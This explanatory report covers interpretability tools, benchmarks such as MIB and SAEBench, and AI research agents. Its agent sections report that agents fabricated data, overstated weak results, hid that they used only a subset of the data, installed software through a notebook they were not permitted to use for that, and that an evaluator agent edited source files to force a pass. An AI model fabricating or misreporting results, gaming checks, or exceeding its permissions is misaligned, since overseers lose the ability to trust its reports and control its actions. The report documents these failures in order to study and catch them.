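Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, in May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship programme, wrote the library. Anthropic's examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Neuronpedia hosts the interface, where a user can type a prompt, get a graph in a few seconds and share it by link. Users generated almost 5,000 graphs in about two weeks. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other methods.

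By August 2025, users could suppress or strengthen features directly from a graph, as in the Albany example. Neuronpedia had also added Qwen3-4B, with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. In January 2026, version 0.3.1 added NNsight as an engine, and Neuronpedia announced that circuit-tracer was no longer limited to select models. A model still needs trained transcoders before anyone can trace it.

The same version fixed a bug that had made some error nodes too large. The bug affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with one kind of transcoder, according to release notes from Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Those graphs would have made the models look harder to explain than they were, so any that researchers relied on are worth regenerating.

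Researchers have also started to fill the gap in explaining attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, went further and replaced attention itself with sparse components. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia could generate graphs with these components for Qwen3-1.7B. The attention components appear as triangles, and selecting one shows the feature pairs that caused it to attend from one position to another. For the Aunt Sally sentence, a user would look for the missing match among those pairs.

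### HeadVis

In May 2026 Anthropic published *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a viewer for attention heads. It plots every head in a model by measures such as how often the head repeats earlier patterns. A user picks a head, browses text on which it is active, and hovers over a token to see which tokens the head attends to from there. For any pair of tokens, the full version can also calculate which features caused the head to attend from one to the other and what it copied.

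One attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why browsing helps. Earlier work had found that it helped the model keep track of the width of a line of text. Ordinary examples in HeadVis suggested two more jobs, linking the parts of split years and of split long words. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part back to the first. But nothing in the viewer suggested that the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this by trying one year after another in a fixed sentence.

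Another head seemed to connect places and people in no clear pattern. After typing in their own sentences, the researchers suspected that it attends to the item that doesn't belong. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Luger and colleagues still found the pattern hard to recognise in ordinary text, and they think it is only part of what the head does.

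The open-source release lacks the box for typing in sentences and the server that does the live calculations. Anthropic published the interface and a specification, and suggests asking Claude to write the rest. In its *headvis* repository, Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained reference implementation. Most people will probably use Neuronpedia's version instead, which covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in June 2026, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

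### When a clear picture is too convincing

A viewer makes it easy to look at one more example, which is how researchers found the line-width head's other functions. It also lets readers examine the evidence behind a published label and disagree with the label.

Published diagrams are much tidier than that evidence. The Dallas diagram has a handful of labelled boxes and doesn't show how doubtful each label is or how much the researchers left out. Ameisen and colleagues often omit necessary but dull features, such as one that recognises a maths problem, and deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain.

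Addition is a good check on feature labels because researchers can run every sum of two numbers below 100 and record exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. One feature detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but it had looked as if it represented a sum ending in 5 because of what came after it in the examples. The researchers expect labels to be worse in vaguer areas, such as the subtle differences between kinds of refusal.

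The result of an intervention can match an explanation by chance. For 36 + 59, Claude normally answers 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the ones digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The first test alone would have made the explanation look persuasive, even though it fails on the other digit.

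## Benchmarks, reproducible pipelines and AI agents

In the addition example, researchers could read and change any activation, but an explanation that fitted one test failed the next. Access alone can't prevent this, because even a successful patch shows only that a location matters, not what it represents. A researcher who chooses the prompts, measure and explanation after seeing some results can also find agreement that wouldn't hold up elsewhere. Benchmarks fix the prompts, interventions and scoring in advance, so researchers can compare different methods on the same test.

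### MIB: scoring a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its four tasks use sentences like the one about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with a fixed set of altered versions for patching. Anyone can submit a method to the public leaderboards, where it is scored on private test data.

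One leaderboard compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's internal connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from the altered prompt. At each size it calculates faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a logit difference, and m(nothing) is its value when every component is replaced. As with activation patching, 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour and 1 means it matches the full model.

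Two scores summarise the results across sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. With made-up values at only three sizes, they can disagree:

| Method | f at 0% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
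| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Method A has the better CPR because its half-size circuit leaves out parts that make the right answer less likely. Method B's circuit includes those parts, so it behaves more like the full model and has the better CMD.

The best method on average was a shortcut called EAP-IG. Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection, while edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of them at once. For a connection from u to v, the estimate is

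s(u→v) = (x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x_u′ are the clean and corrupted activations and the last term is the slope of the task measure L. A slope at one point can mislead if the response is curved. Suppose the output is the square of a single number, and patching moves that number between 0 and 2. The true effect is 4, but the slope at 2 is also 4, so EAP would estimate 2 × 4 = 8. EAP-IG averages the slope over several steps between the two values. With five steps, it would estimate 4.8.

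On the Mary-and-John task in a small Qwen model, EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for EAP, 0.49 for exact patching and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse than its approximations because it was so slow that they ran it on too few examples, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

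A faithful circuit still isn't an explanation, because researchers can find one without working out what any of its parts does. To check whether methods find the right connections, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best method scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, although it had the best CMD of any method on GPT-2.

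### MIB: locating a variable

The other leaderboard tests claims about what an activation represents. Suppose the claim is that a model adds two numbers by carrying the one, and that certain features hold the carry. The benchmark runs 17 + 25, which needs a carry, but replaces those features with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. With its carry removed in the same way, a program that adds by carrying the one would answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such pairs on which the model gives the same answer as the program.

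Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions to fit the proposed variable, did best overall. SAE features did no better than plain neurons:

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 58% | 55% |
| Position of the right answer in science questions, Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 80% | 70% |

These are the scores at each method's best layer. The comparison partly favours DAS, because it trains its directions on the same measure the benchmark uses. However, DAS needs somebody to propose the variable first, while an SAE can suggest features nobody had thought of.

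The 65% score for the carry is hard to interpret because DAS may have missed the right features, or the model may not add by carrying the one. A higher score would support the proposed program only on these kinds of prompts, and the benchmark drops every prompt the model gets wrong.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition that used MIB as its test improved circuit finding by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. Non-linear methods substantially improved the scores for locating variables. That may be real progress, but a more flexible method can also more easily fit a proposed variable that the model doesn't use.

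### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, took on the problem that Google's team had left open, the lack of a reliable test of SAE quality. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them in eight ways:

| Metric | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Put the rebuilt activation back into the model and measure how well it still predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then predict which new texts activate it |
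| Sparse probing | See how well one or a few features identify a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Look for odd gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that ignores some words starting with S |
| RAVEL | Edit features so that the model places Paris in Japan, and check that it still expects Parisians to speak French |
| Unlearning | Suppress features linked to biology and check that the model loses only that knowledge |
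| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier of professions on gender-biased data, remove gender features and see whether the bias goes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the features for one class and check that only that class's classifier gets worse |

The main result was that SAEs with better reconstruction didn't reliably score better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a nested dictionary, were slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity. Most other designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

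In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench tests and found some of the metrics unreliable. The six included a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin co-authored SAEBench, so he had no obvious reason to discredit it.

He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Scores on the newer probing test varied by about 0.2% of their average, while TPP scores varied by 23% with 50 features removed. He then scored SAEs throughout their training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

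For a third check, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could measure directly, so he used SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark of artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. An SAE trains on the activations without seeing the features, and the benchmark then measures how closely the SAE's directions match those features. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the known features. At SCR's standard setting, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one.

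Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP. They are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs had done best, so fewer tests now support that design. Sparse probing held up better, but one version of it made nearly every SAE look almost perfect, with scores above 99%, even though their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small improvements are the hardest to measure. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. On many of the metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily have published a result caused by the random seed.

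Researchers know the true features behind artificial activations, but these activations may not resemble a real model's. In 2026 work that Chanin cites, Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE learned anything in training, unless the researcher also reports a random baseline.

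### Murano and CircuitKIT

A benchmark can only score what a researcher has run, and many experiments consist of scripts that pass data between several libraries. Two packages from the summer of 2026 are designed to combine all the steps of an experiment in one recorded workflow.

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes Murano, a tool that uses nnterp and NNsight to access the model and SAELens to load SAEs. A researcher lists steps in order, such as loading prompts, recording activations, choosing components, patching them and scoring the result. Each step declares which named results it reads and writes. Before running a step, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared type, so a missing result raises an error at that point. All steps use the same notation for locations, in which `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last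 token.

Murano skips values it can't save, usually with a warning, so its record has gaps. It also doesn't check that a step's output has the type the step declared.

CircuitKIT, by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, concentrates on circuits. Its shortest workflow finds a circuit and evaluates it:

```python
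pipe = Pipeline("gpt2", task="ioi")
pipe.discover(algorithm="eap-ig", level="node")
report = pipe.evaluate()
```

The second line produces a `CircuitScores` record of the task, the model, the algorithm, its settings and a score for each component. Other parts of CircuitKIT can use this record to evaluate the circuit, or to prune or edit the model. To compare another method, the researcher changes only the algorithm's name. The package offers 13 algorithms, though its developers have tested only six across several model families. It can also use a researcher's own dataset to build the corrupted half of each prompt pair, which researchers otherwise have to write themselves.

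Holding the settings constant matters because one hidden choice can change which method looks best. To test a circuit, researchers have to replace everything outside it with values such as zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching between these options reversed the ranking of methods. CircuitKIT therefore runs several checks instead of reporting one faithfulness score.

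Both packages depend on other people's software. CircuitKIT uses version 2 of TransformerLens, and support for version 3 is still planned. CircuitKIT's source code is available on the company's own licence terms. Each paper has a table that omits the other package and shows only its own covering every category. Researchers who wanted a common workflow now have to choose between several.

### Murano's two reproductions

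Bayat Makou and colleagues tested Murano by repeating parts of two published studies: the work on Mary and John by Wang and colleagues, and a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark. The 2024 study found a direction in Llama 2's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Adding the direction makes the model more likely to call a false statement true, and subtracting it does the reverse. An effect of 1 means the change covers the whole gap between true and false statements.

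| Finding | Original | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy the correct name | Three heads | The same three had the strongest effects |
| Heads that push against it | Two heads | The same two had the strongest opposite effects |
| Heads that suppress attention to the repeated name act through the copying heads' queries | Yes | Yes for two of the three copying heads |
| Adding the truth direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
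| Subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The main results matched, but some details did not. Patching the third copying head's query slightly raised the logit difference instead of lowering it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three copying heads with their averages, the logit difference rose from 3.48 to 3.52, so this test provided no evidence that the model needs them. Backup heads could explain this result, but the reproduction didn't test for them. In the truth study, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the activations differed from the original by up to 10.5 percentage points.

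Nobody measured whether Murano saved time. The paper explicitly leaves out completion time, running time and error rates. It does compare the length of the core code: the search over heads took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in NNsight, and the truth direction took 10 in Murano and 14 in NNsight. Murano's developers wrote both versions. A fairer test of reproducibility would be to give someone else the saved workflow and see whether they get the same numbers.

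### An AI agent with a notebook

AI agents can now write and run these experiments themselves. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, describes its own agent in Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*. The agent, called Scribe, works in a live notebook, where code runs in separate cells and loaded models stay in memory. A typical session goes like this:

1. A researcher asks a question and supplies example code for loading the model and data.
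2. The agent runs a cell that loads them.
3. It writes a short cell for one experiment, runs it and gets back any text, plots or error messages.
4. If the cell fails, the agent corrects and reruns only that cell. Otherwise it decides what to try next.
5. The notebook keeps the code, results and commentary together for a person to review.

With ordinary scripts, a trivial error after several minutes of loading would force the agent to start over. Goodfire also found that agents using scripts left behind a mess of near-identical files.

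In one trial, researchers gave Scribe a genomics model, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. It found a feature that responds to a type of RNA, but researchers had already reported that feature in a paper on the model. The result is encouraging, though a rediscovery is weaker evidence than a new finding because the agent's underlying model may have been trained on text about the original.

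Goodfire openly describes the agents' failures. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might invent data and plot the trend it expected. Agents described weak results as "meaningful signal" or highlighted the one input in a hundred that worked. They also accepted an impossible 100% accuracy as a breakthrough instead of looking for the bug. In some sessions, an agent that wasn't allowed to install software in the usual way installed it through the notebook instead.

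Goodfire now has other AI agents criticise the work, either during the experiment or afterwards. In one example, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced both. Goodfire expected many of these failures to become rarer, but it gives no failure rates to compare newer agents against.

### MechEvalAgent

Tan (2025) argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. He describes an agent that "validated" a circuit by checking whether each part appeared in a list the agent had been given. The code ran without error but did not test the model.

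Tan's group built MechEvalAgent to find such problems. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It makes three kinds of check:

- **Coherence:** Does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusion?
- **Reproducibility:** Does the code run, and does a fresh attempt give the same results? The agent that repeats the work can't see the original report, and another agent compares the two.
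- **Generality:** Does the finding hold for another model, new data or a related task?

In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent had not disclosed that its code used only the first 20 examples. In another report, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Human research had problems too, including published experiments with no code and a notebook that wouldn't open.

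Human experts identified 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the experts had missed. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% on average for versions that couldn't run the code. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each piece of research. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on work by AI agents and about an hour on work by people.

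These figures need some caution. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each piece. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a project could fail for repetitive code or for errors that an agent later fixed, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. An item also passed only if MechEvalAgent passed it in all three runs, which makes failures more likely.

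The evaluator has some of the same faults as the agents it checks. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts and file restrictions mostly stopped this. Tan acknowledges that his group doesn't yet know how to evaluate the evaluator.

### Running more experiments and finding more that is true

Agents clearly make it easier to run many experiments. Goodfire argues that having several agents work on the same open question can be useful, because the effort is worthwhile if any of them finds something, and because agreement between them counts as replication.

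But more attempts produce more false positives. If 20 worthless ideas each have a 5% chance of looking successful, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The problem is worse if an agent reports only its best result. Agents built on the same language model may also share its mistakes, just as papers that rely on the same SAE dictionary can.

Reviewing 20 results at 2.2 hours each would take a person 44 hours. MechEvalAgent could do a first pass in about 10 hours, but judging by the trial, it would miss nearly a quarter of the failures a person would catch. The number of notebooks an agent produces is therefore a poor measure of how many valid findings a team has gained. A better count would include only results that can be reproduced in a rerun, beat a random baseline and hold on new data.

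### Whether agents make shared tools less useful

If an agent can write code for any experiment in minutes, a shared library may not be worth maintaining. Some reported cases support this view. Goodfire's agent steered an image generator from only a minimal description of the task, and Anthropic suggested asking Claude to write HeadVis's missing server. Murano's saving of 18 statements also matters less if an agent writes the code.

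The agents' failures, however, suggest that shared tools are still useful. Bai and colleagues traced many errors to loading models, setting up software and getting the shapes of residual streams and attention heads wrong, all problems that access libraries are designed to solve. Goodfire found that agents, like people, work best with clear, well-documented software. Shared tests may matter even more, because an agent that writes both the experiment and its validation can get both wrong in the same way, as in Tan's example. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes an agent that would try several editing methods and benchmark their side effects before choosing one. This is only a plan, but it would be much easier to carry out if the methods shared an interface.

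Libraries can also cause problems, and some of the errors in Bai and colleagues' trial came from mismatched interfaces. None of these sources compares the same agents on the same tasks with and without a shared library, which would directly test whether the library helps. In the cases so far, agents seem to reduce the value of software that mainly saves typing and increase the value of tests they didn't write.

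TransformerLens may end up depending on both Claude and its own verification suite. In April 2026, Larson was developing a tool that would use Claude to draft an architecture adapter from a model's Hugging Face identifier. A contributor would then finish the adapter and run the suite on it. Larson hopes to automate the whole process eventually. By September the library covered nearly three times as many architectures, but its maintainers haven't said how many of the new adapters Claude drafted. If Claude does write most of them, contributors will depend more on the suite, which has already missed errors in compatibility mode.

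## Tooling teams, lone maintainers and individual researchers

Even if Claude drafts every new adapter for TransformerLens, somebody still has to decide which models matter, review the code and help the user whose old script has stopped working. Four of the groups that build interpretability tools organise this work differently:

- Anthropic puts engineers inside its interpretability team, where they build tools for their colleagues and for their own experiments.
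- NDIF is a public facility that a team at Northeastern University runs with a government grant.
- Decode Research is a small non-profit that builds and operates Neuronpedia.
- TransformerLens is an open-source library with one primary maintainer at a time and many occasional contributors.

A lot of the field's code comes from individual researchers, who write it for one paper and then move on to the next.

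### Who decides what to build

Anthropic limits its investment in infrastructure for a research idea until the idea shows good results, because many ideas fail. When the team began training sparse autoencoders, it didn't know whether they would work. It invested in infrastructure for larger experiments after good results made it more confident. This policy helps explain why the team used a shuffling method that eventually took days. The engineers could have built one that scaled to petabytes at the outset, but they would have wasted the effort if the autoencoders had failed.

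By June 2024, Anthropic's team expected engineering to be one of the major bottlenecks to progress in interpretability, although its early papers had needed little engineering. The team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. Anthropic did not estimate how much research time it was losing overall, but both of its examples involved more data than the original software could handle.

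The team has since grown, but Anthropic's job advertisements from around January 2026 don't give a new headcount. *Research Engineer, Interpretability* describes a job running experiments, building tools for the team and helping other teams use its work to make models safer. According to *Research Manager, Interpretability*, managers set the direction together with a research lead who doesn't manage people.

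The 2025 circuit-tracing paper has 27 authors. Its contributions statement has separate headings for methodology, case studies, infrastructure and tooling, and the interactive graph interface. The people who built the interface are therefore credited as authors. Other Anthropic teams trained the models and supported the computer cluster, so the author list understates the labour behind the paper.

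NDIF's founders settled much of its agenda before the service had users. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes a plan for shared access to large models, workshops for students and researchers across the country, and a partnership with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges that promotes public-interest technology. Given this plan, project leader David Bau and co-leader Jonathan Bell would struggle to justify a service that suited only their own laboratories.

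Decode Research's priorities mostly come from the researchers it works with, and Neuronpedia's early history shows why that matters. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in 2023 and turned it into a role-playing game in which players explained neurons, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game helped with only one part of one research question, as Lin later acknowledged. In early 2024 he dropped it on the advice of Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, and turned to the more useful project of building tools for researchers.

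TransformerLens's recent maintainers came from software engineering and sought out users to learn what researchers needed. Bryce Meyer, who took over in April 2024, had worked as a software engineer for nearly 15 years but was not a researcher. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he says he spoke to about a dozen people in his first weeks. One of their most common complaints was that the library didn't support the models they wanted to study. His successor, Jonah Larson, offered users calls and planned a permanent survey.

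### How a user's problem reaches the builder

At Anthropic, the people who build the tools often use them too. Team members switch between research and engineering, so a researcher whose experiment is too slow may be the one who speeds up the system, without having to write a bug report or persuade someone else that the problem matters. Outsiders don't have this advantage. Anthropic doesn't maintain the public version of HeadVis, for example, so outsiders who find a fault in it have to fix it themselves.

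NDIF's users are further from its developers. According to its home page, they come from more than 100 universities and labs, and many will never meet the team. Emma Bortz, technical outreach manager since 2024, is part of the solution. She organises workshops and plans how to attract a wider range of users, according to Northeastern University's *Emma Bortz*. Workshops let staff see where beginners get stuck, which is useful because beginners may give up without reporting anything. For urgent faults, however, an outreach manager adds a step between the user and the engineer.

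In early 2024, on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, Lin listed a lack of feedback first among the things that could make Neuronpedia fail. He wanted researchers to tell him quickly and bluntly when an idea wasn't useful. By March 2025, as the site grew, he had more requests than he could handle. Each collaboration took engineering time, and Lin also had to discuss the details with the researchers and check that he had implemented their method correctly. He published the code partly so that researchers could write the technical parts themselves, while Decode Research handled the interface and scaling.

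Users of TransformerLens can submit fixes as pull requests, but somebody has to review them. When Meyer started, many had been waiting a long time. These fixes were already written, so in this case users were waiting for a reviewer more than for programmers. Within a month he had dealt with all the waiting pull requests and merged about 30, from around 20 contributors, though the list of reported problems was still long.

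### Finding time for maintenance

Maintenance is hardest to fit in when the same person also has to build new features. In early 2024, Lin was working more than 70 hours a week. He did all the coding, design, testing and bug fixing, looked for grants and answered requests. He later closed the page describing this workload because it was out of date, but new features continued to compete with maintenance for time. Before releasing Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, Decode Research paused most major changes for two months to reorganise and document it. Lin still had to write tests for all the services and improve the documentation, and he thought the biggest risk was that others would find the code too hard to use.

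TransformerLens had accumulated similar problems by 2024. Minor updates had renamed or removed parts of the library, so someone with code for version 1.0 couldn't safely upgrade to version 1.17. The website sometimes documented features that users couldn't install yet. One file had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and contained 18 interdependent components.

Meyer split up the file and adopted a strict rule that only a major new version could remove anything. He also marked two old options for removal in version 3.0, and Larson removed them two years later, as announced. Rules like this let a researcher reopen a notebook after a year and expect it to run.

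Many models were too large for the library's automatic tests, so Meyer proposed testing small versions with random weights. Contributors did this for MiniMax-M2 after his time as maintainer.

NDIF can divide maintenance among more people. In 2024 Northeastern University advertised for a *Principal Research Software Engineer* to work on both the servers and the interface. The university wanted someone with experience of interpretability methods as well as machine learning, who would understand what users were trying to do. According to NDIF, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois provides the computing, so the developers in Boston don't have to run a supercomputer.

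Anthropic also had to leave some engineering for later. Its circuit-tracing team knew of a way to skip the calculations for inactive features when training a cross-layer transcoder, but hadn't implemented it. Skipping them could in principle cut the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or up to nine for the 18-layer model in the paper.

### What outsiders can use

In-house tooling teams work most closely with the researchers who use their tools, but they share the least with outsiders. Anthropic has never released Garçon, and outsiders can't run the company's tools on Claude's internals. People outside the company have still benefited from its engineering in two ways.

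Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work on the public version of circuit tracing, in collaboration with Decode Research (Anthropic, 2025). Lin says Anthropic also spent a lot of time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it properly. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode Research and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had published a joint study of circuit analysis. Four teams divided the work of building and testing eleven types of transcoder. Lin thinks one team would surely have been slower, which is plausible, although nobody timed a single team doing the same job.

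Companies' internal tools also influence public ones through researchers who leave. After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda modelled TransformerLens, a free library, on the company's internal tool Garçon.

The other three groups release much more. TransformerLens and NNsight are free to install, and since March 2025 anyone has been able to run a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own model and data. NDIF keeps some models loaded and says it can load other open models on demand, including checkpoints saved partway through training. This could help researchers who want to use a newer model.

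In April 2026, Neuronpedia released a viewer for an OpenAI model in which most of the weights are zero. Lin and colleagues warned that the work had not been fully validated and told researchers to be careful with it. A small team that supports many new methods soon after they are published will sometimes have to choose between releasing a tool early and testing it properly.

### When someone leaves

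Decode Research has lost a key member. An early proposal on Manifund listed Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges. A funder later wrote there that "Curt", the main member with a research background, had decided to move on. The funder had asked a researcher named David to apply for support and then funded his whole proposal. This is almost certainly David Chanin, who helps maintain SAELens and by 2026 was writing Neuronpedia's announcements with Lin. Decode Research regained research expertise, but it needed a funder who noticed the gap and knew a suitable researcher.

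Losing Lin would be harder to fix. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names him as the primary contributor. Somebody else could now take over the public code, but Lin said when he released it that people unfamiliar with it would find it hard to extend.

TransformerLens has changed maintainers twice. Bloom asked Meyer to take over in March 2024, after the two had been chatting. Meyer worked part-time and hoped to do the job full-time for at least a year. He stepped back in February 2026, and Larson, a former colleague of his, replaced him. Larson had been following the redesign since the previous summer and contributing since the autumn. Meyer kept helping him until version 3.0 came out in April.

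The second handover is a good model because the new maintainer learned the code before he was responsible for it. Both handovers depended on someone knowing a suitable replacement. Libraries that never found a new maintainer are less likely to become well-known examples, so two successes don't show that open-source handovers usually succeed.

NDIF has formal jobs that the university can advertise again, at least while the grant lasts, but a new hire wouldn't automatically know what the last person knew. When Neuronpedia switched several models to NNsight in January 2026, it thanked Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Bau by name for their support, and also thanked Clément Dumas, who wrote nnterp. If one of them stopped working on their library, Neuronpedia could have trouble even if nobody left Decode Research.

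Lin released another tool, interp-engine, in August 2026. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents it as a fast, standardised engine for interpretability. It may make Neuronpedia less dependent on other groups' libraries, but it also gives Decode Research more software to maintain.

Anthropic can move engineers between projects and has more people to cover when someone leaves. Its code is private, so outsiders can't tell how well this works. They can more easily follow the development of circuit-tracer, whose code is public. Michael Hanna, one of the fellows who wrote it, was still adding features nearly a year after its release. A contributor from Meta had helped him support a new type of transcoder, which suggests that at least one other person had learned part of the code.

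### Code for a single paper

A researcher who writes code for one paper can fit it to that paper's question without considering other users. For example, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are trying to explain individual weights in the same OpenAI model. They set one weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of text. They then read samples on which the effect was small, medium and large, looking for a rule they can write as a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters. Most users of a general library would never need a viewer for these samples, so its maintainer would have little reason to build one.

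After publication, a researcher has already received credit for the paper, and fixing its code for strangers takes time away from the next one. This makes neglect likely, and some of the published experiments that Bai and colleagues checked came with no code. Some researchers share their work anyway, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did when they put their early results on a public website.

Single-purpose tools also leave other people to connect them. The paper *Circuit-Tracer* says its library was built partly because the software for finding, viewing and testing circuits was complex and spread over several libraries.

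AI agents have made single-purpose code much cheaper to write. Lin and colleagues estimate that starting a project or building a tool often takes only a few dollars and a well-written prompt, but they find that the resulting work is poorly organised and hard to discover. Their solution is a public directory of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. The directory may stop people from building the same thing twice, but a listed tool can still be broken or abandoned.

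While still learning interpretability, Zach Goldfine built software that helps an AI agent replicate a paper on a new model and submit the results in a standard format. His first draft replication used six open-weight models to repeat an Anthropic study of emotion concepts. The project's value will depend partly on whether he or someone else keeps reviewing the submissions.

### Whether dedicated teams do better

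The different arrangements have produced different things, and each has left important work undone:

| Arrangement | What it delivered | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers inside Anthropic's research team | Garçon, dashboards for millions of features, circuit tracing on Claude | Maintained public versions of most internal tools |
| NDIF | NNsight and shared access to very large models | Access for researchers with no US affiliation or collaborator |
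| Decode Research | Neuronpedia and public versions of other groups' methods | Full tests and documentation, as of March 2025 |
| TransformerLens's maintainers | One interface for more than 140 architecture families | Starting a run partway through a model, and a fix for VaultGemma in compatibility mode |
| Researchers writing for one paper | Methods fitted to a particular question | Support after publication, in many cases |

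These cases aren't a controlled comparison, because nobody gave the same job to a team and a lone maintainer with equal money and experience. Anthropic's engineers had Claude, a large computer cluster and help from the rest of the company, so their results can't be credited to how they organise their work. TransformerLens's later maintainers started with Nanda's design and a large group of users.

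The cases support a narrower claim, that some jobs need a team. Keeping a 405-billion-parameter model available to the public takes hardware, security and people to fix it when it fails. A part-time volunteer probably couldn't do all of that. Training dictionaries on petabytes of activations also needs a team.

For other jobs, a small group can do very well. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists eleven announcements between March 2025 and August 2026, covering collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. That is a lot for a group with one main builder, though the count doesn't measure how well each feature worked. The announcements sometimes fell behind, and Decode Research subtitled its November 2025 post "We Waited Too Long to Release an Update Post".

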